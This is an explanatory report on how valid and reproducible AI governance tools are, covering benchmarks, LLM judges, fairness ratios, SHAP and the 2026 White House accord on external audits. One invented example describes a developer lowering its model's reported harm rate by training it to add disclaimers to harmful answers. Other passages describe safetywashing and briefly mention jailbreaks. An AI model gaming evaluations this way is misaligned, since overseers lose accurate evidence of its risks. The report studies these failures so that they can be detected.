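# Evaluating the validity and reproducibility of AI governance and auditing tools

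## What AI governance tools are and what it means for one to be valid

An AI governance tool is any instrument for assessing, scoring or documenting an AI system or the company that built it. Regulators, buyers, researchers and developers rely on these tools when deciding whether to release, buy or restrict a model. Some are questionnaires that an official can fill in over an afternoon, while others are programs that hold thousands of conversations with a chatbot overnight. Most produce a number, grade or verdict, which people who did not see the test then act on.

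How much we can rely on a tool's result depends on validity and reproducibility, and neither guarantees the other. A tool is valid to the degree that its result reflects what it should measure. A result is reproducible if other people get the same result when they repeat the work.

*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report from the nonprofit research group World Privacy Forum, surveys the AI governance tools that governments and international bodies publish. It defines them as instruments for "mapping, measuring, or managing AI systems and their risks" in a way that puts trustworthy AI into practice. The second half of that definition is a problem because it covers only tools that work, while the report found that many tools in use around the world could cause new problems or a false sense of confidence unless somebody evaluates the tools themselves. The looser definition above also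 includes tools that fail, which an assessor needs to consider.

### The main kinds of tool

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, one of the best known, has about 16,000 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Small differences in how evaluators put the questions to a model can change its score, so they use a harness, which is shared software that sends test items to a model, collects its answers and scores them in a fixed way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publishes a harness called Inspect. The part of a harness that marks each answer is called the scorer, and it can be a few lines of code, a person or another model.

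Fairness and explanation toolkits developed around a different kind of AI system, one that ranks job candidates or loan applicants. IBM's AI Fairness 360 computes many measures, including the ratio of a system's approval rates for two groups of people. SHAP, a popular explanation method, splits a single prediction into contributions from each input, so a lender can see how much an applicant's income and missed payment each affected the result.

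Automated auditors are newer. In Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, one language model plays the user and holds a long conversation with the model under test, and a second language model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception.

Scoring rubrics assess a model's maker rather than the model itself. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asks a panel of experts to give AI companies letter grades. Kaye and Dixon list government self-assessments from Canada and Dubai, which produce a score from answers given by the organisation under assessment.

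Audit standards are another kind of governance tool. An audit assesses a system or organisation against stated expectations so that others can hold someone to account, and a standard is the written list of those expectations. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a current example, AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. The American accountants' body now offers it together with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over its data and systems, and the package includes new technical tests every quarter.

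These kinds of tools rely on one another. An auditor working to a standard may accept a benchmark score as evidence, the benchmark runs in a harness, and the harness sends the answers to a language model for marking. A marking error therefore affects the score and any certificate based on it, but nobody can see the error from the certificate.

### How a measurement can be repeatable and wrong

A tool's construct is the property it is meant to measure. Nobody can directly observe constructs such as fairness, safety or skill at chemistry, so the tool's makers choose observable things to measure in their place. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting score reflects the construct and not something else. Reliability, a separate property, is how little a measurement changes when someone repeats it on the same thing.

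A bathroom scale shows how far apart the two can lie. A person who weighs 70 kg steps on it five times and reads 73.0, 73.1, 73.0, 72.9 and 73.0. The readings barely move, so the scale is highly reliable. It is also 3 kg out. Each reading is the sum of three parts:

reading = true weight + bias + noise

Here the bias is 3 kg and the noise is about 0.1 kg. Averaging many readings reduces the noise by a factor of the square root of their number, but doesn't change the bias. The average of a thousand weighings would be very close to 73 kg, which is still 3 kg from the true weight.

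If instead the noise were 10 kg and the bias zero, the average of many readings would be right, but any single reading would be close to useless. Classical test theory, the standard statistical treatment of educational and psychological tests, defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people tested. The correlation between a score and anything else cannot exceed the square root of that share, so reliability limits validity but does not guarantee it. For example, a test with a reliability of 0.64 can correlate at most 0.8 with the thing it should predict.

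The scale example also shows the difference between reproducibility and replication. Reproducibility means that another team gets the same result from the same data, code and settings, as when a neighbour weighs the same person on the same scale and also reads 73 kg. This agreement rules out a misread dial or a made-up figure, but it doesn't reveal that the scale is faulty. Replication means that an independent team tests the same conclusion with new data or its own implementation, as when a clinic uses its own scale, reads 70 kg and so exposes the fault. Writers on AI often swap the two words or use them as synonyms, so a reader who sees "reproducible" in an audit report should check which of them the auditors did.

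Even after the owner repairs the scale, a doctor learns little about a patient's body fat from a correct reading of 70 kg, because a muscular patient and a fat one can weigh the same. Specialists in testing therefore judge validity for a particular use of a score, and they ask for several types of evidence before accepting that use, including expert review of the items and comparison with other measures. Kaye and Dixon describe the same problem in AI tools as a gap between what people want a tool to accomplish and what it does accomplish. They add that scores are especially prone to this problem because a single figure looks easy to read.

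### A running example: 200 harmful requests

Most of what follows uses one invented example. A company is about to release a chat model. An assessor's tool sends the model 200 harmful requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent or emptying a stranger's bank account. An LLM judge, which is a language model used as the scorer, labels each answer harmful or not harmful. It labels 20 of them harmful, so the tool reports a rate of 10%.

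Suppose the judge passes any answer that opens with a disclaimer ("for educational purposes only"), whatever comes next. If the model gave 40 harmful answers and half of them opened that way, the tool reports a rate of 10% when the true rate on these requests is 20%. It will report 10% again if it is rerun, even by another laboratory. The bathroom scale's error is also repeatable, but it adds 3 kg to everybody, so the scale still ranks people correctly. The judge's error is worse because it depends on the model. A rival model that gave 30 harmful answers and never used a disclaimer would score 15%, and would look more dangerous than the first model although it is safer. A developer could also lower its model's reported rate by training the model to open more answers with disclaimers, without changing what follows them.

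Nothing in the figure of 10% reveals any of this. An assessor has to go looking, and the questions run roughly in the order in which the work does:

1. What property should the 10% stand for, and what evidence connects the two? "Gives harmful answers to these requests" is a far smaller claim than "is unsafe to release".
2. Does the tool suit this system and this decision? Kaye and Dixon borrow the medical term "off-label" for uses outside a tool's design, and requests written for a general chatbot may fit a bank's customer-service assistant badly.
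3. Are the 200 requests themselves sound? Some may be harmless after all. Others may have been public for years, so that the model met them in training, a problem that evaluators call contamination.
4. Did the assessor record the model version, the settings and the judge's instructions fully enough for someone else to get 10% again?
5. How far might the figure move with a different 200 requests, or with a second run of the same ones?
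6. Would people who read the answers mark the same 20 as harmful? Would they even agree with each other? Inter-rater reliability, the degree to which independent raters give the same mark to the same item, answers the second of these.
7. Does the tool catch a model that everybody already knows to be unsafe? A known-answer test, often with a deliberately planted fault, would have uncovered the disclaimer problem within an hour.
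8. Does the rate hold for real users, who persist, rephrase and attach files? This is external validity, the degree to which a test result holds under the conditions of real use.
9. Has an independent team reached the same conclusion with its own requests and its own code?
10. Does the final report tell its readers who did the work, what access they had and what they left out?

A tool can do well on nine of these and fail on the tenth. The disclaimer-blind judge would pass question 4 without difficulty.

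### Why the question is pressing in December 2026

Until this autumn, companies that build frontier models (the most capable at the time) mostly decided for themselves whether to let outsiders check their safety work. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six of them (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In the accord, "super intelligence" is just the president's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

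The accord has four layers. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave, appoint an internal team to check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee receive reports from all of them. One clause covers the outside audit. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes it as saying that companies will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

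The accord's clause on assessment gives little detail. Desai objects that the accord does not define who qualifies to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. An assessment firm could help design a set of controls, agree to a narrow scope and then report favourably on its own work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of this kind and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is correct, as anyone can confirm by reading the clause.

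The words "as intended" leave a second gap, which is probably the larger one for validity. Suppose a company uses the disclaimer-blind judge to monitor its model. An auditor could confirm that the judge reads every answer, logs every mark and raises an alarm at the agreed threshold, and could truthfully report that the control operates as its designers intended, even though the judge would still miss half the harmful answers. A stricter auditor would take "intended" to mean the control's purpose, which is to catch harmful answers, and would test the judge on answers already known to be harmful. The clause can be read either way, and the first audit is much cheaper.

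On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for the promises. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, reports that each company will hire its external auditor by the end of the month, but there is no deadline for completing the audits. (The December statement lists SpaceX where the accord had xAI.) The minimum internal standards for the safety controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may pick their auditors a month before they have settled what the auditors will check. The commitments remain voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The industry could still produce common criteria. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for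 White House AI task force*, reports that the task force may let company leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, which would give the audited companies a role in writing the criteria used to audit them.

Requirements elsewhere are more binding. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it for valid and reproducible evaluations. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors there have a little over a year to develop methods that would satisfy the ten questions above. The auditors the six companies hire this month will have to start with existing benchmarks, harnesses and judges.

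## Stating what a tool should measure and testing whether it does

An auditor using an existing benchmark must first determine what its scores are evidence of. In the running example, the company wants to treat 10% as a measure of its model's safety, but the tool has produced only a language model's marks on 200 answers. Any claim about safety based on those marks depends on several decisions, and a mistake in any of them can make the claim false without changing the figure.

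### The chain from construct to claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes these decisions as a sequence. A benchmark's makers start from a phenomenon (the construct), choose a task to represent it, score the answers with a metric, and then make a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. It helps to write down a definition of the phenomenon before choosing the task, because two people who both want to measure "safety" may mean different things by it.

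| Step | In the running example | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Safety | Readers have different properties in mind |
| Definition | Refusing to help people do serious harm | Leaves out harm nobody asked for, such as deceiving the user |
| Task | 200 harmful requests, each sent once | The requests may cover some kinds of harm and miss others |
| Metric | Share of answers that an LLM judge marks harmful | The judge passes anything that opens with a disclaimer |
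| Claim | "Safe to release" | Reaches far beyond 200 single messages |

In American health care, a mismatch between what a tool was meant to measure and what it predicted did damage. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes software that chose patients for programmes offering extra care. Its makers wanted to find the patients who would benefit most, assumed these were the patients with the greatest need, and used predicted future costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on their care than on that of equally ill white patients. When Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such system, only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Engineers usually test a model by checking its predictions on new cases, and this software could have passed that test because it may have predicted costs very well.

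The metric can go wrong even when the task is sound. Suppose we want to know whether a model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the reported confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), where lower is better. It splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

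For answers given at the same confidence, the Brier score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), where c is the confidence the model reports and p is the share of those answers it gets right. Only the first part measures calibration, and lower scores are better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 100% is overconfident, but it gets a better score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models on MMLU questions and found that their Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. An error measure built from the first part alone had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy on the same questions.

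People tend to broaden their claims after they see the results. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, but they ask for a clearer argument when people extend the claim from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". In the running example, concluding "safe to release" from the 10% figure also needs evidence.

### Kinds of evidence

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, start with two easier cases. In the first, the tester has an outcome to check scores against, which gives criterion evidence. For example, a block-arranging test is useful to an employer if its scores predict job performance, even if the employer doesn't care about arranging blocks. In the second, the tester can say exactly what the test should cover and draw items systematically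 from that material, which gives content evidence. Neither approach is enough for a construct like anxiety, because nobody accepts a single outcome or list of tasks as fully defining it, so the tester has to build a case from many partial checks.

Their example is a psychological test, X, whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also sweat over bad marks. Further results favour anxiety. X has a correlation of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness, and patients with an anxiety diagnosis score highest. Later writers call this agreement between measures of the same construct convergent evidence. X also has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which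 would be surprising for a measure of ambition. This is discriminant evidence, which shows that a score does not simply reflect some other construct.

Convergent evidence misleads when the measures share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its makers count a new arrest as reoffending, although police arrest some innocent people and miss many offenders. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but we would learn little about crime from the agreement. Similarly, a second benchmark that used the same judge, which ignores disclaimers, would seem to confirm the 10%.

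The psychologist Samuel Messick added a further kind of evidence, the consequences of using a score. Jacobs and Wallach explain that, in this view, a measurement's effects on the world are part of its validity. For example, many US school districts used scores calculated from pupils' test results to decide which teachers to keep. Schools responded by manipulating the scores and teaching to the test, which weakened whatever connection the scores had with good teaching. Critics object that Messick's view makes validity so broad that nobody can say where to establish it, and Freiesleben (2026) repeats this objection in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. An assessor can avoid the dispute by asking separately whether the 10% is accurate today and whether it will stay accurate once developers have a reason to lower it.

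Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of validity. Five are content, convergent, discriminant, predictive (a form of criterion evidence) and consequential validity. The other two are face validity, meaning that the results look plausible, and hypothesis validity, meaning that they support interesting hypotheses about the construct. One of the teacher scores clearly lacks face validity, because an experienced New York teacher got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so an assessor should expect a stronger or weaker case for a tool's validity rather than a definitive pass.

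For the running example, an assessor could first list the kinds of harm that matter and count the requests under each. Chemists and fraud investigators could then grade several models' answers to check whether their ranking of the models matches the tool's. Criterion evidence, such as whether models with higher rates later cause more confirmed misuse, is harder to get before release.

Safety tests especially need discriminant evidence, which shows that a score does not reflect something else, such as a lack of ability. A model that cannot explain how to make a nerve agent will give a useless answer, which a competent judge will mark harmless, so the model will look as safe as one that understood the request and refused. Asking both models ordinary chemistry questions of similar difficulty would tell them apart.

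### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Many published benchmarks come with little of this evidence. Bean and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, dating from 2018 to 2024, and found 2,189 that matched their search for language model benchmarks. GPT-4o mini screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. From these, 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about the phenomenon, task, metric and claims.

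About 22% of the papers did not define what they measured. Of the papers that did, 47.8% gave a contested definition, meaning that the phenomenon (such as "harmlessness") has many possible definitions or no clear one.

Benchmark makers often chose items for convenience. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, they took all the items from datasets that were easy to get, and in another 27.0% they took some of the items from such datasets. Reusing an existing exam can introduce limits that are easy to miss. For example, AIME is a mathematics competition taken without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. We therefore can't tell from a good AIME score how well a model handles awkward numbers.

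Only 16.0% of the papers used a statistical test or an estimate of uncertainty to check whether chance could explain the differences they reported between models. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

These percentages also depend on reviewers' judgement. When second reviewers coded 46 of the papers, agreement between reviewers, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The share of contested definitions is therefore less precise than its decimal place implies, though reviewers should find it easier to agree on whether a paper contains a statistical test. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences, including some that regulators are likely to see.

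Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a short checklist:

1. Define the phenomenon, say what the definition leaves out, and measure any separate parts separately.
2. Measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon. If answers must follow a strict format, for instance, test that skill by itself.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task, preferably by random or stratified sampling (drawing a set number from each category).
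4. Acknowledge the limits of any reused dataset, and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination, for example by keeping some items private.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models, and justify the number of items.
7. Analyse the errors. If models fail for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon, the benchmark may need changing.
8. Justify the benchmark's construct validity by explaining each step from the definition to the claim.

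They apply the list to GSM8K. The benchmark's makers wrote the problems from scratch and reported the spread over repeated runs, but they kept no problems private and did no error analysis. Models later did much worse on a fresh set of similar problems, probably because the originals had leaked into training data. In the running example, the seventh recommendation would help soonest, as long as the assessor reads both the answers the judge passed and those it marked harmful.

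### How well common benchmarks cover the risks in the EU code

Content evidence is easier to gather when someone else has already listed what a test should cover. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's Code of Practice lists capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) that developers should evaluate when they assess large-scale risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked six well-known benchmarks against 13 capabilities and nine propensities from the code. Five of the six appear regularly in developers' own reports, and the sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, is a newer set of expert-written questions. The team first checked a language model against expert labels on 597 questions, then used it to label all 194,955 questions by which of the 22 categories each one tested.

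| Category in the code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Power-seeking or resistance to changed goals | 15 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
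| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |

The team also grouped the categories under the code's four systemic risks, using its own mapping because the code doesn't provide one. Harmful manipulation accounted for 88.2% of the questions; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for 1.7%; cyber offence for 0.8%; and loss of control for 0.4%.

There is little reason to trust the large numbers. MMLU accounts for 88,648 of the hallucination questions, mainly because the labelling treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. The team also counted 115,700 questions in MMLU, about seven times as many as the exam contains, apparently because the published files include many practice questions from other datasets.

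Some of the smaller numbers are also doubtful. The labelling model classified 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. This label is difficult to believe because the benchmark consists of very hard academic questions. The label also accounts for more than half of the apparent coverage of chemical to nuclear risks. Most of the questions under loss of control are about ethical theory and come from philosophy exams.

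The zeros are more reliable, because generous labelling would have raised them. But they cover only six benchmarks. The team left out coding benchmarks, and it notes that companies also commission specialised tests, which are often confidential. WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone mount a biological, chemical or cyber attack, was already available but is not among the six. An auditor who receives only scores from these six has no real evidence about loss of control and should ask for other tests.

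An assessor could do the same count by hand for the running example. Suppose 150 of the 200 requests concern fraud and two concern biological weapons. A model that refuses everything except those two would get a rate of 1%, which is better than the 10% for the company's model.

### Telling safety apart from general ability

A benchmark can cover the right topics and still mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren and colleagues tested safety benchmarks for this problem in 2024. They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and used principal component analysis to combine each model's results into one capability score. This method finds the weighted sum of scores along which the models differ most, and here that sum captured 71% of the variation. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' safety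 ranking and their capability ranking, with every safety score turned so that higher meant safer.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
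| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −31.4% |
| HarmBench, automated jailbreaks (TAP) | Resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological attacks | −87.5% |

For comparison, math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. ETHICS and TruthfulQA were about as strongly correlated with general ability as two exams in the same subject are with each other. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability. A company could train a larger model and present its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

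A test can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with model capability. Jacobs and Wallach argue that two measures should correlate only as far as their constructs are related, and more capable models may hold fewer misconceptions. But an auditor shouldn't accept a rise in such a score as evidence of special safety work, since scaling up the model would probably have raised it anyway. A low correlation is little evidence of validity, because random numbers would also have one.

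The HarmBench results are closest to the running example because they also come from sending models harmful requests, here combined with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). They suggest that such tests measured more than ability. But with only 26 models, a correlation near −30% is hard to distinguish from zero. The models, which include Llama 2 and Mixtral, are also several generations old. Ren and colleagues advise repeating the calculation as training methods change, and an assessor today would have to do so.

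### Separating several abilities from a model's size

A single capability score can't show whether a mathematics benchmark measures mathematics in particular. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, tries to recover several distinct abilities from a table of benchmark results. It starts from factor analysis, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus error:

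x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's scores, f the list of its hidden abilities, L the table of weights and e the error. Convergent and discriminant evidence then become conditions on the weights. If two benchmarks test mathematics and a third tests history, both mathematics benchmarks should have positive weights on a mathematics ability, and the history benchmark's weight on that ability should be smaller than either of theirs.

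Earlier researchers who fitted this equation to language models found one dominant factor, and some of them compared it to general intelligence in humans. Kearns suspected that it was largely a stand-in for size, since larger models do better at almost everything. The thesis's structured capabilities model therefore makes each ability depend on n, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model):

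f = w log n + whatever size does not explain

The vector w sets how strongly size affects each ability. The model also relates ability to score with an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, because accuracy levels off near the guessing rate and near 100%.

Kearns fitted the equations to the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles. In ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the puzzle sets shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets these as simple parsing and counting, reasoning with some common sense, and keeping track of many steps.

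These results support the size term less than the thesis suggests. A version of the model with the S-shaped curve but no size term gave nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Adding the size term improved two indices that weigh a model's fit against its complexity, but the version without it fitted the data slightly better before accounting for complexity.

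Kearns also tested prediction by holding out one puzzle set at a time and using the weaker 80% of results on it to predict the top 20%. The structured model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The improvement over the existing method was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single puzzle set.

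The thesis turns convergent and discriminant evidence into a calculation that anyone can repeat on public results. The calculation needs scores for many models on many benchmarks, so it can't validate one tool in isolation. Kearns tested no safety benchmarks, and it is an open question whether refusing harmful requests would emerge as a separate factor.

### Can anyone validate a measure of something contested?

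People disagree about what safety and fairness are, so a critic may object that there is no standard for judging whether a score is valid. One example is the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Angwin and colleagues showed that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups. These are two kinds of fairness, and researchers then proved that a tool like COMPAS cannot satisfy both when the groups reoffend at different rates. More data would not settle which kind matters, because the disagreement is about what fairness is.

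Jacobs and Wallach answer that this is a disagreement about values, which people should discuss openly instead of hiding it in a choice of formula. A tool's makers can state which understanding of fairness they have adopted, and others can then test whether the tool measures that. This reply works, but the makers will have validated a measure of only one kind of fairness, and readers who see only the word "fairness" on the result will assume it covers more.

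Cronbach and Meehl offer a more hopeful answer, based on the history of temperature. People once judged temperature by touch and had only a vague idea of it. Then they noticed that mercury expanded when things felt hotter, that observers agreed more about the mercury than about the feeling, and that melting points were nearly constant on the new scale. Physicists eventually explained why. People came to trust the thermometer over the sense of touch they had first used to check it. On this view, a rough idea of safety is enough to start with, and measurement will sharpen it.

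Freiesleben proposes defining a contested construct by its expected relations to other constructs, and writing these down before building a benchmark. For reasoning, he would start from an established theory of human abilities, which relates reasoning to memory, processing speed and other abilities. Safety has no comparably established theory. The psychologist Denny Borsboom has objected that few psychological terms can be defined this way, and that a measure is valid only if a real property causes its scores. Freiesleben thinks this requirement is too strict for language models, whose inner workings researchers only partly understand. Kearns is sceptical of borrowing human theories at all and cites Ilić and Gignac, who sorted benchmark tasks by the same theory of human abilities and could not get an acceptable fit to the results of 591 language models.

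The thermometer succeeded because different signs of heat moved together, but signs of safety often don't. In Ren and colleagues' results, the ETHICS ranking has a correlation of 82.2% with capability, and the sycophancy ranking has one of −66.8%. These figures imply that the two rankings have a negative correlation with each other, somewhere between −97% and −13%. Models that did well on one benchmark therefore tended to do badly on the other, and an average of the two would hide both results. Assessors would do better to validate narrower properties one at a time than to use a single safety score. The running example's tool could measure one such property, how often the model gives usable help in reply to a single harmful request, once somebody has fixed the judge and balanced the requests.

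## Checking that a fairness or explanation tool suits its use

A tool that measures a narrow property well can still mislead when someone uses it in a setting it wasn't designed for. Suppose a bank sends the 200 harmful requests to a customer-service assistant that only discusses accounts. The assistant refuses them all and scores 0%. But the bank is mainly worried that the assistant will read out another customer's balance to a caller who asks politely, and none of the 200 requests tests that.

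Every method depends on assumptions about where people will use it, and software makes those assumptions easy to miss. A program that compares approval rates will run on any table with the right columns, whether the rows represent job applicants in Ohio or medical claims in Chile.

### What the World Privacy Forum counted

Kaye and Dixon looked for this kind of misuse in their 2023 report. They surveyed more than 30 tools and related documents from 13 national jurisdictions, then reviewed in detail the 18 that fully met their definition of a governance tool. They searched these for three methods that researchers had criticised: SHAP and LIME, which explain individual predictions, and fairness measures based on the four-fifths rule, a US test for discrimination in hiring. Seven of the 18 contained at least one of these methods.

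| Tool | Method found | How it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's bidding terms for AI purchases | LIME | A possible way to explain a model |
| Inter-American Development Bank's data science handbook | Shapley values (the basis of SHAP) | A detailed workbook section |
| India's principles for responsible AI | SHAP, LIME | A brief mention |
| Singapore's fairness method for banks and insurers (Veritas) | Four-fifths rule, AI Fairness 360, Aequitas, SHAP, LIME | References in its guidance |
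| Singapore's AI Verify | SHAP, AI Fairness 360 | Part of the software package |
| US Government Accountability Office's AI framework | AI Fairness 360 | An example of available guidance |
| OECD's catalogue of AI tools | All three | 15 catalogue entries |

Kaye and Dixon counted tools that did no more than mention a method. The American framework is on the list because it names IBM's AI Fairness 360, although they object to one algorithm in that toolkit. The 38% therefore shows how far the three methods had spread through official documents, not how many tools give wrong results. Press coverage blurred this difference. Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, wrote that more than a third of the tools had "critical flaws". The true share of flawed tools could be lower than 38%, or higher, since Kaye and Dixon searched for only three methods.

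### The four-fifths rule

American federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. It compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages the group, whether or not the employer intended it to. The employer can then defend the procedure by showing that it relates to the job. The guidelines also allow exceptions, so a smaller gap may still count as adverse impact and a larger one may not.

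Suppose 10 men and 10 women apply to a small firm, which hires five of the men and three of the women. The impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60, so the firm fails the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 0.80. With eight hires, only a split of four men and four women would pass. A lottery, which is perfectly fair, would produce that split just 35% of the time and fail the rule the other 65%.

Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply to an employer, which hires 5,000 of the men and 4,200 of the women. The ratio of the hiring rates is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84, so the employer passes the 0.8 threshold. If hiring were random, the two rates would almost always be within two percentage points of each other, but they are eight points apart. The gap is not due to chance. It may have an innocent cause, such as a difference in experience, but anyone who checks only the 0.8 threshold will not look for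 it.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the user counts. Singapore's Veritas project covers fraud detection as well as lending. Suppose a bank's system flags 2% of one group's customers as suspected fraudsters and 1% of another's. The ratio is 98 ÷ 99 = 0.99, which passes easily, if the user counts the customers who aren't flagged, but 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 if the user counts those who are. In hiring, the convention is to count the people selected, but in fraud detection being selected is the harm, and the rule came with no guidance for that case.

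Programs that compare one characteristic at a time can miss a disadvantaged group, a problem researchers call fairness gerrymandering. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the employer selects 50 Black men, 50 white women, 30 Black women and 30 white men. Black and white applicants are selected at the same rate, and so are men and women, so both ratios are 1.0. But Black women are selected at 0.6 times the rate of Black men.

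Some software changes data as well as measuring it. The "disparate impact remover" in AI Fairness 360 edits the input data so that each group has a similar spread of values while people keep their rank within their own group. This can close a gap in selection rates without anyone finding out why the gap existed. Kaye and Dixon trace the algorithm to a 2015 paper that turned the 80% threshold into a mathematical definition.

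Most of these problems come from using 0.8 as a pass mark. The ratio is harmless as a description of two rates, and New York City's hiring-audit law requires employers to publish it but sets no pass mark. The head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces American employment discrimination law, said in 2023 that the rule was only "a check" at the start of an investigation.

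### What SHAP and LIME compute

SHAP borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951 for sharing out the winnings of a team game. The "players" are the model's inputs, and the "winnings" are the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction. An input's share is the change in the prediction when that input becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known:

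share of input i = average over all orders of [v(inputs before i, plus i) − v(inputs before i)]

Here v is the model's average prediction when only the listed inputs are known. Suppose a lender's model gives the average applicant a 60% chance of approval, but gives 20% to one applicant with a low income and several missed payments. The prediction for this applicant is 50% when only the income is known and 40% when only the missed payments are known.

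| Order | Effect of income | Effect of missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first (60 → 50 → 20) | −10 | −30 |
| Missed payments first (60 → 40 → 20) | −20 | −20 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | −15 | −25 |

The two values add up to −40, the difference between 60% and 20%. Many other explanations would add up to the same total, so the match alone doesn't show that this one is right. A model usually can't run with an input missing, so SHAP software has to replace the missing input with values from other people, and there is more than one way to choose those values.

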